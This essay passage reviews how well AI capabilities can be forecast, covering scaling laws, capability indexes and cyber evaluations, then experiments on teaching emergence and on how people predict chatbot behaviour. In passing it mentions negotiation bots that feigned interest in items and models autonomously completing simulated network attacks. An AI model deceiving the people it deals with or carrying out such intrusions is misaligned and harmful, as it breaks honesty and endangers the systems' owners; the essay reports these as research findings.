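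They are right that a jump in a score reveals little about what changed inside the model. Their definition is less useful for forecasting, because it concerns how a model does something, not whether it can. They say that language models have yet to show emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving many problems with a few compact ideas, but a model without it could still break into a server by brute force. They also suggest that training may have implicitly "programmed" models to do arithmetic, meaning that the data determined the function. Someone who thinks a programmer wrote rules for each ability could easily take this as confirmation.

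### From computing to tasks

Researchers now have better methods for predicting scores on particular tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) explains that accuracy often follows a simple curve as computing increases, if everything except scale stays the same. Some researchers first predict the loss, then use it to predict the score. Others sort tasks into groups and forecast only the predictable ones.

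These methods work less well outside controlled experiments because developers change the data and the post-training from one model to the next, and models trained with similar amounts of computing can end up with very different abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that tasks also differ a lot in how performance changes with scale, so a curve that fits one may not fit another. It concludes that reliable prediction is still a challenge even with carefully chosen measures.

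### A trend that held

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The institute reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024.

A simple forecast would have done remarkably well. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a rate of 14.8 points a year. A straight line through those two scores would have predicted a best score of 162.4 for 9 June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5. This comparison benefits from hindsight, because it uses scores as Epoch calculated them in 2026.

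The same straight-line forecast would have failed two years earlier. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, a gain of 3 points a year. Extending that line gives about 136 for June 2026, which is some 26 points too low. Scores rose faster because of reasoning models, which developers train with rewards to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training improved by only about 6 points a year. The index is predictable as long as nobody finds a much better way to train models, and the trend can't be used to predict when somebody will.

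Progress can also be very uneven even when an index rises steadily. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard maths problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its top tier in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 scored 88% on a corrected version of that tier. Yet Fable 5 was less than one point above the previous best model on Epoch's index. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models were struggling to learn from experience in a complex board game.

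### Trends that broke

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. AISI then tested two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that both "substantially exceeded" both trends.

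AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was 16 minutes. Doubling every 8 months would bring that to 32 minutes eight months later, and doubling every 4.7 months would bring it to 52. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that AISI estimated at over eight hours, on every attempt.

AISI cautions that the error in this figure could be large in either direction. It had only six long tasks, and human timings for only some of them. The models scored so close to perfect that it couldn't work out where they would start to fail. It also limited how much text each model could process per task. Without that limit, the success rates would have been too high to calculate a figure at all. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend, and it says its fitted curve is "not a future prediction".

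A later version of Mythos Preview did better than the original and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. Someone who assumes that abilities change only when a company announces a new model would not have predicted this improvement.

The best AI score rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best AI score of 0.50% when it released the test in March 2026. The best score was about 30% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps track of. No scaling law covers that difference, which came from engineering around a trained model.

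Astra's improvement looked much smaller on the Intelligence Index, another combination of many tests. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relays that Astra performed about as well on it as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. But Artificial Analysis (2026), which makes the index, found a large change on one of its other tests, where Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%.

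In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. Roughly, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra "meets the Critical threshold". Until then, the company was unsure whether a model it already had could do this, which is a more basic problem than failing to predict what its next model will be able to do.

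Forecasts of a slowdown are also hard to get right. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the length of software tasks AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. The causal argument is sensible, but in May AISI calculated from METR's results that the length was still doubling about every four months. Globaia summarises an assessment of Anthropic, dated 5 November 2026, in which METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months and a significant risk that progress would speed up further. METR called this estimate subjective, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

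### Ability, date or size

People who say that an AI result surprised them could mean that they never expected the ability, that it came earlier than they expected, or that it was stronger than they expected. In most of the 2026 cases, someone had named the ability in advance. OpenAI defined its Critical level before any of its models met it, and the ARC Prize Foundation published its games before any model could play them well, so only the timing could be a surprise. The same is true of FrontierMath. In the case of AISI's tasks, people already knew that models could hack but were surprised by how much the models had improved.

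The dispute between Wei and Schaeffer is also mostly about when an ability appears, measured by model size instead of date. Both sides accepted that large models could add, but they disagreed about whether anyone could have predicted this from the small ones. Word in Context is closer to a surprise about the ability itself, since OpenAI's researchers had doubted that a model of GPT-3's design could do the task at all.

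The clearest surprises come from behaviour that no one had thought to test. Facebook's researchers had no measurements of how well their negotiation bots could feign interest in items they didn't want, and Anthropic's researchers had no reason to look for a two-path method of addition until they found it. Scaling laws and indexes can't predict such behaviour, because there are no results to extrapolate until someone writes a test.

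A good forecast of a broad index should be at least as accurate as extending a straight line, and it should allow for a change in training methods that bends the line. On a single named test, even specialists have been wrong by a wide margin within a few months, so an honest forecaster gives a wide range of dates. For abilities that nobody has named, a forecaster can say that there will probably be some and that developers will find them only by looking.

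## Does teaching the causal structure correct the misunderstanding?

If people misunderstand AI partly because they don't understand, in general, how patterns can arise from many interactions, then teaching them this should help. In 2005, Chi made the same prediction about school science, suggesting that students who learned the causal structure of emergent processes could recognise it in many topics that confuse them, including electricity, heat and evolution. She and others have tested this on science topics, but researchers interested in AI have tried teaching people about language models directly.

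### Electric current

James Slotta ran the first test between 1993 and 1995 for his doctorate under Chi, and it was published in a journal in 2006. Beginners tend to think of electric current as a substance, like water in a pipe, so they may expect the first bulb in a circuit to use some of it up. Physicists describe current as the net drift of many charges, all responding to an electric field at once. Slotta gave university students without a science background problems in which the wrong answers matched the idea of current as a substance, and asked them to explain their choices.

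One group took a computer lesson on emergent processes, with animated examples such as predators and prey or the behaviour of gases, but none involving electricity. A comparison group did a computer task that taught nothing about these processes. Both groups then studied the same text on electric current. Afterwards, the group that took the lesson chose better answers and talked about current differently. Slotta (2010) later described the lesson as "hitting them over the head" with the new category.

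This is good evidence of transfer, because the lesson and the test had no subject in common. The change in how students talked is weaker evidence. The students had just spent a long lesson on the features of emergent processes, and some may have applied the new vocabulary to electricity because the researchers were obviously interested in those features.

### Diffusion and heat

Chi's *Learning about Emergence and Heat Transfer* describes a 2005 experiment in which she randomly assigned 41 eighth- and ninth-graders at a private school to two groups. The students worked on laptops after class on four consecutive days.

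The experimental group began with a general lesson that paired processes that look alike. For example, planes fly in a V because the lead pilot tells the others where to go. Geese also fly in a V, but each one moves to where it meets the least resistance behind another bird. The comparison group read about the nature of science instead.

Both groups then studied diffusion with the same simulations. The experimental group's text described diffusion as emergent, and questions during the simulations asked pupils to look for emergent features. The comparison group read ordinary textbook passages and answered questions that only drew attention to what was on the screen. Finally, both groups took the same lesson on heat, with text from a popular textbook.

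Both groups improved a lot on diffusion, and the experimental group improved more (p = 0.004, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the teaching had no effect). Chi and colleagues appear to describe the same experiment in a 2012 paper. Grotzer, Solis and Derbiszewska (2014), in *Leveraging Fourth and Sixth Graders' Experiences to Reveal Understanding of the Forms*, put the experimental group's advantage in that paper at about one standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average pupil in the experimental group did better than about 84% of the comparison group.

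That is a large effect for a few afternoons of teaching, but the experiment can't show that the general lesson caused it. The experimental group also got different text and questions about diffusion. Chi says she combined these changes because she wanted to know whether the materials worked at all and had too few pupils to test each part. Grotzer and colleagues point out that the 2012 paper reports no difference between the groups on the diffusion pre-test. They infer that the general lesson didn't help with diffusion until someone taught diffusion in the same terms.

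On a test about emergent processes, the experimental group improved by 1.23 standard deviations between the first and second attempts. The comparison group improved by 0.75, although its general lesson had been about the nature of science. Those pupils may have learned from seeing the questions before or from the diffusion simulations. Their improvement suggests that the experimental group's general lesson accounts for only part of its gain.

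For heat, the experimental group improved significantly and the comparison group didn't, but the difference between their improvements was not significant. Chi thought the pupils knew too little about energy and related ideas to benefit.

### Engineering students

Engineering students don't have that problem. In *Repairing Student Misconceptions Using Ontology Training* (2010), Yang, Santiago Roman and colleagues, including Chi and Slotta, tested 60 third- and fourth-year students at an American university. They chose volunteers who had taken more than one course in thermodynamics, heat transfer or fluid dynamics, and randomly assigned them to two groups of 30.

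On the first day, one group learned to tell sequential processes from emergent ones. The sequential example was building a skyscraper, where steelworkers make the building taller and electricians wire it according to the architect's plan. The emergent example was a crowd jamming a doorway, where everyone is trying to get out and nobody intends or directs the jam. This group then studied diffusion as an emergent process. The other group read about the nature of science and studied diffusion with no mention of emergence.

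On the second day, both groups had the same lessons on heat transfer and on microfluidics, the study of liquids in very small channels. The students had not studied microfluidics before, so that lesson tested whether the first day's lesson would help them with a new subject.

| Test | Taught about emergence | Comparison group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, right answers out of 19 | 15.4 | 13.9 | 0.037 |
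| Heat transfer, gain in right answers out of 18 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.823 |
| Microfluidics, right answers out of 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.027 |
| Diffusion, explanations using emergent ideas out of 22 | 17.0 | 3.0 | below 0.001 |
| Microfluidics, explanations using emergent ideas out of 6 | 4.1 | 0.6 | below 0.001 |

The microfluidics result is the most encouraging, since both groups had the same lesson on the subject. But the groups differed by less than one question on a five-question test. Because there were three tests of right answers, a common correction for multiple comparisons would require p below about 0.017, and neither positive result meets that threshold.

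The teaching failed again for heat, this time with engineering students who had plenty of background. Yang and colleagues suggest that the questions may have measured understanding poorly, or that earlier courses on heat may have interfered with learning. The second explanation contrasts with Chi's, which was that the pupils knew too little. Both could be true, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and the experiments themselves give neither much support.

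Students who took the lesson used emergent ideas in nearly six times as many explanations of diffusion as the comparison group, but answered only about 11% more questions correctly. An explanation counted as emergent if it had at least one of the right features, such as a clear description of a process moving towards equilibrium, so a student could meet that standard by repeating a phrase from the lesson. Someone could likewise learn to say that a chatbot's abilities "come from training" and still expect it to look up every answer.

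### Recognising a process without help

In everyday life, people have to notice for themselves that a process is emergent. Dongchen Xu's master's thesis under Chi, *Distinguishing Emergent and Sequential Processes by Learning Emergent Second-Order Features* (2015), tested whether a short lesson makes this easier. Xu asked 132 psychology students to sort descriptions and videos of processes into two unlabelled groups. The processes included lions hunting, a skyscraper being built, sand dunes forming and a Wikipedia page being edited.

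Between two rounds of sorting, the students spent about 40 minutes on one of four lessons. In three of them, they compared birds and planes flying in a V, then population growth in humans and in ants. Their average scores in the second round were:

- 0.65 for those who worked out the features of emergent processes and then read the right answers
- 0.62 for those who read about both kinds of process and explained the differences
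- 0.59 for those who worked out the features but never saw the right answers
- 0.59 for those who learned only about sequential processes

The four groups did not differ significantly overall. In Xu's planned pairwise comparisons, the first group did better than each of the two groups that scored 0.59, but by less than one process out of twelve.

Xu's baseline of 0.5 also makes the scores look better than they are. Under the scoring rule, each pile takes the label of whichever kind of process is more common in it, so even random sorting can't score below 0.5. Someone who sorted all twelve processes by tossing a coin would average about 0.61. Most students seem to have sorted by something other than the kind of process, such as whether people were involved. Of the twelve comments each student could make about the sorting, an average of 0.25 used emergent ideas before the lesson and 0.51 after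 it.

Xu concludes that emergent features are learnable and that the lesson was too short. The second conclusion is plausible. The first group's result also suggests that students need to see the right answers, because it is hard to work out an unfamiliar idea from its opposite. *Learning from self-explaining emergent phenomena* gives some support for having students work out part of the explanation themselves. In its controlled experiment, students who explained diffusion to themselves learned more than those who read about it, although an earlier study had found no such benefit.

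### More time and a simulation

Charles and d'Apollonia (2004), in *Developing a conceptual framework to explain emergent causality*, gave students much more time. They chose nine highly motivated 17- and 18-year-olds at a college in Quebec and met each one alone for five one-hour sessions over seven weeks. The students explored three StarLogo simulations (slime mould, a gas, and wolves and sheep) while a coach asked them to explain what they saw.

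All nine learned to describe several levels of organisation, local interactions between the parts, and behaviour that follows probabilities. But only one developed a sophisticated understanding of randomness or nonlinearity, in which a small change can have a large effect or a large change a small one. Charles and d'Apollonia think the belief that everything has a definite, predictable cause may be one of the hardest to change.

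The exception was a student they call Greg, and he struggled with randomness as well. At first he called the slime mould program "a deterministic system", because its programmer had limited what could happen. He had a point, since computers usually produce "random" numbers by calculation. In an interview a year later, he compared chance events to a pebble thrown into a river, which might change the river's course but almost certainly won't. This is the longest follow-up in any of these experiments, but it covers one student, the most successful of nine, and his answer also drew on his biology course.

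The study had no comparison group, and it measured understanding largely by counting what students talked about. Decentralised control, the idea Resnick thought people find difficult, made up less than 1.5% of the coded remarks for each simulation. Students may have missed it, or they may have found it too obvious to mention. Charles and d'Apollonia acknowledge this problem, and also that the simulations may not have shown nonlinearity very well. They cite a study by Eric Klopfer and Tim Um in which fifth- and seventh-graders came to understand random events, but only late in a 14-session course.

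### Starting from what pupils already know

Chi thinks teachers have to introduce emergent processes as a new category, but Levy and Wilensky, like Grotzer and colleagues, think teachers can build on pupils' own experience. In Levy and Wilensky's study, ten sixth-graders explained how a class spreads out in a gym, then took part in activities about the spread of rumours and disease. The pupils often sorted individuals into small groups, such as rows of children, three or four friends who hear a rumour together, or families of deer. They could reason about these groups more easily than about every individual at once.

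Grotzer and colleagues taught 40 fourth- and sixth-graders in four or five classroom sessions and interviewed eight of them before and after. This is an earlier presentation of the study that asked about children on a rug. The pupils often reasoned about distributed causes without help, but they had the most trouble when interactions reinforced each other, as when people in a noisy cafeteria keep talking louder to be heard over one another.

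Even good results can be ambiguous. Joshua Danish and colleagues used a simulation to teach first- and second-graders how bees collect nectar, and the children got better at explaining the hive's behaviour. Grotzer and colleagues point out that the children may have worked out the hive's behaviour from what individual bees do, or may just have seen that a hive with dancing bees collects nectar faster.

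Teaching causal structure can also help with processes that Chi wouldn't call emergent. In 2003, Grotzer and Basca reported that pupils understood ecosystems better after lessons that explicitly taught them about causal patterns such as chains and cycles. Pupils often consider only the first link in a food web's long chains of effects. The result supports the idea that telling people what form a cause takes helps them understand, but it doesn't show that people lack a category of emergent processes.

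None of these studies shows which approach is better, because none compared a group taught in Chi's way with a group taught from everyday experience. In 2018, Susan Yoon and colleagues reviewed 75 studies of teaching about complex systems in schools and called for more systematic work on teaching methods.

### Would the same lesson work for AI?

A teacher couldn't simply add chatbots to Chi's list of examples, because training has only some of the attributes of an emergent process. A student who had learned that emergent processes have no controller and no important parts might conclude that developers have no influence over what a model can do.

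A lesson about AI therefore has to cover both what developers choose and what training determines. One way to do this is to let students make some of the choices and watch the result.

### Students who train a language model

Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, tried this at a Finnish university. They built the Little Language Machine, a program that trains a small language model in a web browser. A student chooses a model size and a body of text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare. The smallest model has about two million weights and works one character at a time. The student watches the loss fall as the output changes from random characters to more or less coherent text, usually within minutes, and can then change the text or train for longer and compare the results.

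Pope and Tedre used the program in a compulsory first-year computing course that had not yet covered machine learning. Students first wrote short answers about how and why language models sometimes produce text that is wrong or makes no sense. For homework, they trained models, tried them out and wrote about what they saw, then answered the same questions again. This took a week, and 162 students completed every step and agreed to take part in the research.

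The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. Pope and Tedre tested the rise in data explanations with a method meant for two separate groups, although the same students answered both times. The rise is large enough that a suitable test would almost certainly detect it too.

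The cause of the change is less clear because there was no comparison group. The pupils in Chi's experiment who read about the nature of science show how much scores can improve without the lesson being tested. The homework also required students to choose datasets and write about how training changed the model, so the training data was an obvious answer when they were asked the same question again a few days later. A comparison group could have spent the week prompting a finished chatbot, or could have read two pages on training. If the readers had changed their answers just as much, the two pages would be a quicker way to get the same result.

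The students' new answers may also fit the small model better than large models. Many wrote that there was too little training data or that the training was too short. That explains the errors of a model trained on a few stories for ten minutes. It doesn't explain well why ChatGPT invents a court case, since ChatGPT's makers trained it on an enormous amount of text. Some students may have learned how their own model fails and assumed that every model fails the same way.

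The old answers weren't all wrong. Pope and Tedre count "a web search failed" as a misconception, but many chatbots do search the web. A coding scheme for today's products would need to separate students who know this from students who think the model is a search engine.

Most importantly, the questions were about errors. A student could blame a wrong answer on bad data and still believe that programmers wrote the rules behind the right ones. Pope and Tedre's program seems well suited to correcting that belief, because students can see the model produce words even though nobody typed in spelling rules. To test this, Pope and Tedre would have to ask students where the model's abilities come from, and ask again some months later.

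### Five-minute videos

The experiments in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* had comparison groups. In November 2024, Allison Chen and colleagues recruited 470 American adults without specialised knowledge of AI or computing. Some watched one of three videos, and the others watched none. The machine video explained how large language models generate text, the tool video covered what they are good for, and the companion video described them as possible social partners.

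All three videos included the same short account of how language models learn from data, so only the people who watched no video can serve as a comparison for judging its effect.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Watching a five-minute video did not make people more sceptical on average. The average rating was 2.51 for those who watched a video and 2.44 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. But those who watched a video were more confident in their ratings, at 4.95 compared with 4.47. The machine video barely changed the ratings of mental capacities, unlike the companion video.

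Some of the ratings had little room to fall. On average, participants rated emotional capacities 1.75 and physical ones, such as feeling tired, 1.12. They rated cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, 4.60, but that isn't clearly a mistake, because someone who fully understands training might still say that a language model reasons.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 604 people that measured behaviour as well as beliefs. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions and saw a reply to each from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that authorities have completely banned diving there.

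People chose Theta's answer about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. They chose it less often when Theta's reply contradicted itself, and this drop was larger among those who had watched the machine video. That group chose Theta's answer for 87% of the consistent replies and 57% of the inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants.

Explaining how a model produces text may encourage people to notice contradictions, which is a sensible habit. The habit was of limited use in this experiment, because Theta was right in half of its self-contradictory replies and wrong in half of its consistent ones. Participants weren't good at spotting errors in general, and if anything they agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. All the videos explained learning from data, so the extra caution after the machine video probably came from its explanation of how models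 generate text or from its comparison to a machine.

Neither experiment included a question about where a model's abilities come from. A participant could have learned from the video that a model's knowledge comes from text and still given the same rating for "knowing things".

Chen and colleagues measured only immediate effects, but one result suggests they may fade quickly. Half of the second experiment's measurements came after people had answered the eight questions with Theta's help. Among people who had watched the companion video, ratings of cognitive capacities averaged 5.83 for those who hadn't yet used Theta and 5.41 for those who had, so a few minutes with an unreliable chatbot undid a good part of the video's effect.

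## Does better understanding lead to better forecasts?

Correcting someone's understanding of training would be more useful if it also helped them predict what AI systems can do. People with different beliefs about where a chatbot's skills come from can still make the same predictions. They would all expect it to name the capital of Australia, whether they think programmers wrote its skills, think it looks up its answers, or know about training. To find out whether understanding helps, researchers need questions on which these people would make different predictions.

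### What each belief implies

If programmers wrote each skill, skills should arrive one at a time, as companies finish them. None should be unwelcome, because nobody would write a skill they didn't want. The best way to forecast would be to find out what companies plan to add.

People who think of a chatbot as a database should expect it to do well on facts that someone has written down and badly on new problems. If they ask about a book that doesn't exist, they should expect it to find nothing, as a library catalogue would, so invented references should baffle them. They should also expect future chatbots to store more facts, but not to solve problems that nobody has solved.

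People who know about training should expect many skills to improve together, because one set of weights produces them all and more data or computing can help with most of them. They should expect the fastest gains where text is plentiful or a computer can check the answers, as in coding, but also some failures that seem odd to people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, point out that ChatGPT passed a business-school course but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A language model receives that word as one or more tokens rather than ten letters, which makes counting the letters harder.

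Suppose ten skills each have an even chance of appearing in next year's models. If programmers work on each skill separately, the chance that at least eight appear is about 5%. If the skills mostly depend on the same improvements in training, having eight or more appear is much more likely, and so is having hardly any. Someone who assumes programmers work on each skill separately would therefore underestimate the chance of both outcomes.

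Forecasters who know about training still face a lot of uncertainty. They can expect odd gaps in an AI's abilities without knowing where the gaps are, and they can use "odd gaps" to excuse any failure afterwards. Someone who pictures the AI as a database may forecast just as well for a chatbot that searches the web, at least on questions of fact. A person who thinks the machine willed its own abilities has very little to forecast from, unless they also have a view about what it wants.

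### Judging one answer by another

Most people form their expectations of a chatbot from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* by showing people a test question and asking how likely a language model was to get it right. They then showed how a model had answered a different question and asked people to revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, maths, literature and puzzles chosen to be hard for language models. They didn't name any model.

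When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, people usually didn't change their estimate. The researchers compare this to how we judge other people. If someone can answer college physics questions, we expect them to manage elementary maths, but we learn nothing about their knowledge of Japanese literature.

This can go badly wrong with language models, though it is a sensible way to judge people. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about consumer spending, then failed at basic arithmetic. It correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality is based on, but couldn't identify which of two scenarios was clearly wrong. It also kept track of footballers who swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem. This last failure should also surprise anyone who thinks the model's skills were programmed, since a rule for swapping players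 would have worked both times.

Such mistakes can make a more capable model give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. Impressed by the second model, the user gives it ten questions of each of the three kinds, and it gets the ten single-variable calculus questions wrong.

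To see how often this might happen, the researchers trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. They then used its predictions to stand in for people's beliefs about eight models. They scored each model on each question with this formula:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the confidence people would have had in the model, and α is how much more a mistake matters than a correct answer. They averaged the scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1.

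When mistakes counted as much as correct answers (α = 1), GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca scored worst, at 0.466. Alpaca scored best, at 0.392, and GPT-4 worst, at 0.379, when mistakes counted 99 times as much. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

Their figures do show the reversal, but it is very small. With α at 99, almost the whole score comes from questions that the model got wrong, so the two scores mean that people would have given either model, on average, a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed. That is a lot of misplaced confidence, but hardly more for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. BERT's predictions are also only an estimate of what people would have believed.

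### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Teachers learn more from a pupil's mistake on an easy question than on a hard one. Suppose a strong pupil gets 99% of easy sums and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 80% and 20% right. A teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. The chance that the pupil is strong falls to 33% if they get a hard sum wrong, and to about 5% if they get an easy one wrong.

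Dreyfuss and Raux think people apply the same reasoning to AI, and call this human projection. They gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others.

They then paid 222 participants to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on these problems, and 911 to predict how ChatGPT would do. For each additional 10 percentage points of people who had failed a problem, participants rated a person's chance of solving it about 6.5 points lower, and ChatGPT's about 3.2 points lower. Their ratings for ChatGPT should not have dropped at all. Participants seem to have adjusted for ChatGPT not being a person, but only by about half as much as they needed to. Their estimates for ChatGPT also fell further after it failed an easy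 problem than after it failed a hard one.

In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right. People got 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones right, while the AI got 66% of each. The best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

About half the participants saw a named AI that seemed to type out its answers. The rest saw what the researchers called a "black box", described without human terms. After 60 choices, 34% of those who saw the named AI chose it for both colours, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. In the first group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the second. Using the AI for both colours doesn't lower the score much. On 20 problems, ten of each colour, it gets 13.2 right on average, compared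 with 14.4 for the best policy.

The black-box group made better choices without learning anything about training. Dreyfuss and Raux had only removed some of the cues that encourage people to think of AI as a person. This seems to conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding that human-like wording barely changed people's opinions of AI. But Hou and colleagues' participants read articles and gave opinions, while Dreyfuss and Raux's chose between a person and an AI 60 times and saw how each choice turned out. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment also had fewer than 60 people in each group, so the result needs repeating.

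Projection can also make people trust AI too little. *ParentData*, a parenting website, has a chatbot called Dewey that sometimes answers the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of useless answers in which one was a more understandable mistake than the other. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to put the seat in the car would be useless, but more understandable than one about baby food.

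Of the 451 people who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% asked for a link to Dewey at the end instead of a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the 454 who saw the strange ones. Most of Dewey's answers were in fact very useful. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use Dewey, so the experiment is better evidence about first impressions than about lasting habits.

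Later work only partly supports this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The researchers made one, three or five of the attempts fail, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded.

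Participants bid an average of $0.27 after seeing one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The average bid was $0.23 when the failures were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Participants who saw failures on easy diagrams lowered their general expectations of AI by more, but this difference was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.036).

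These participants saw all ten results in order of difficulty, followed by a summary, so they had a good chance to spot the pattern. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI that is unlike a person if they can predict what it will do. Their example is the calculator, which people use without hesitation even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. Few users could explain how a calculator multiplies. People can therefore learn from experience to predict a machine well without understanding how it works, at least if its abilities stay the same from year to year.

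### Expecting AI to choose as people do

Many questions that people put to AI have no right answer, such as how much to give to charity or how much risk to take with savings. In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make choices of this kind for themselves. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though they didn't know this. Some of the average results were:

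| Problem | People's own choice | Prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems that people had also faced themselves, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On the scale used by He et al., where 0 means the prediction matches people and 1 means it matches GPT-4o, the nine results ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. These results slightly overstate the accuracy of the predictions because the measure ignores direction. In the bet on tripling tokens, for example, people predicted that GPT-4o would be bolder than people, but it was more cautious.

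Participants also expected the AI to make choices like their own. Someone who gave a stranger 10 tokens more than average tended to predict that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more than others predicted. To check that participants weren't just repeating their earlier answers, He and colleagues added a problem that participants hadn't faced before, and generous people still expected the AI to be generous. In September 2025, 300 other people predicted the choices of humans instead. They projected their own preferences to a similar degree, but their average predictions were far more accurate.

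People who used AI more often didn't make better predictions. This fits the surveys in which daily users knew little more about AI than everyone else. It suggests that ordinary use may not be enough to improve predictions, since users rarely learn from it what a chatbot would do in a prisoner's dilemma.

The models in these experiments are all old by the standards of 2026. Dreyfuss and Raux say their results for ChatGPT 3.5 don't describe the best models. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o chose without reasoning first, so a newer model might well choose differently. The habit of projecting our own preferences onto AI is likely to last longer, because it doesn't depend on what the AI chooses.

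None of these researchers asked participants how they thought AI worked, so we can't tell whether those who knew about training made better forecasts. The results do suggest that people don't always use the beliefs they report in surveys. Nearly half of Americans told pollsters that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Someone relying on that belief would expect ChatGPT to answer hard sums as easily as simple ones, and to have no attitude to risk. Participants who expected it to struggle with hard sums, or to bet as they would, were predicting its behaviour as if it were a person.

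### Who expects expert-level AI?

Forecasts of future abilities are also hard to judge because nobody knows the right answers yet. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The survey included a quiz on what AI can do today and questions about "expert-level AI", meaning systems that pursue complex goals independently and match skilled human experts on a wide range of tasks.

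Among people who got at least 12 of the 16 quiz questions right, 86% thought that someone would develop expert-level AI, compared with 74% of those who got 8 to 11 right and 59% of those who got 7 or fewer. For superhuman AI, the figures were 77%, 66% and 54%.

This is a correlation, and there are several possible reasons for it. High scorers were older, richer and more likely to have been to college, and each of these groups was also more likely to expect expert-level AI. The largest such difference was between households earning over $100,000 (82%) and those earning under $50,000 (67%). That is well short of the 27 points between high and low scorers, but the differences could add up. The quiz also rewards people for saying that AI can already do certain things, such as deceive humans. Someone inclined to believe impressive claims about AI would gain marks on those questions and would also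 expect more from AI in future. (The quiz includes things AI couldn't do, such as experience emotions, which limits this effect.)

People who answered that expert-level AI wouldn't arrive may have had politics in mind. The answer they chose was that something would prevent its development, so they could have thought the technology feasible but expected governments to stop it.

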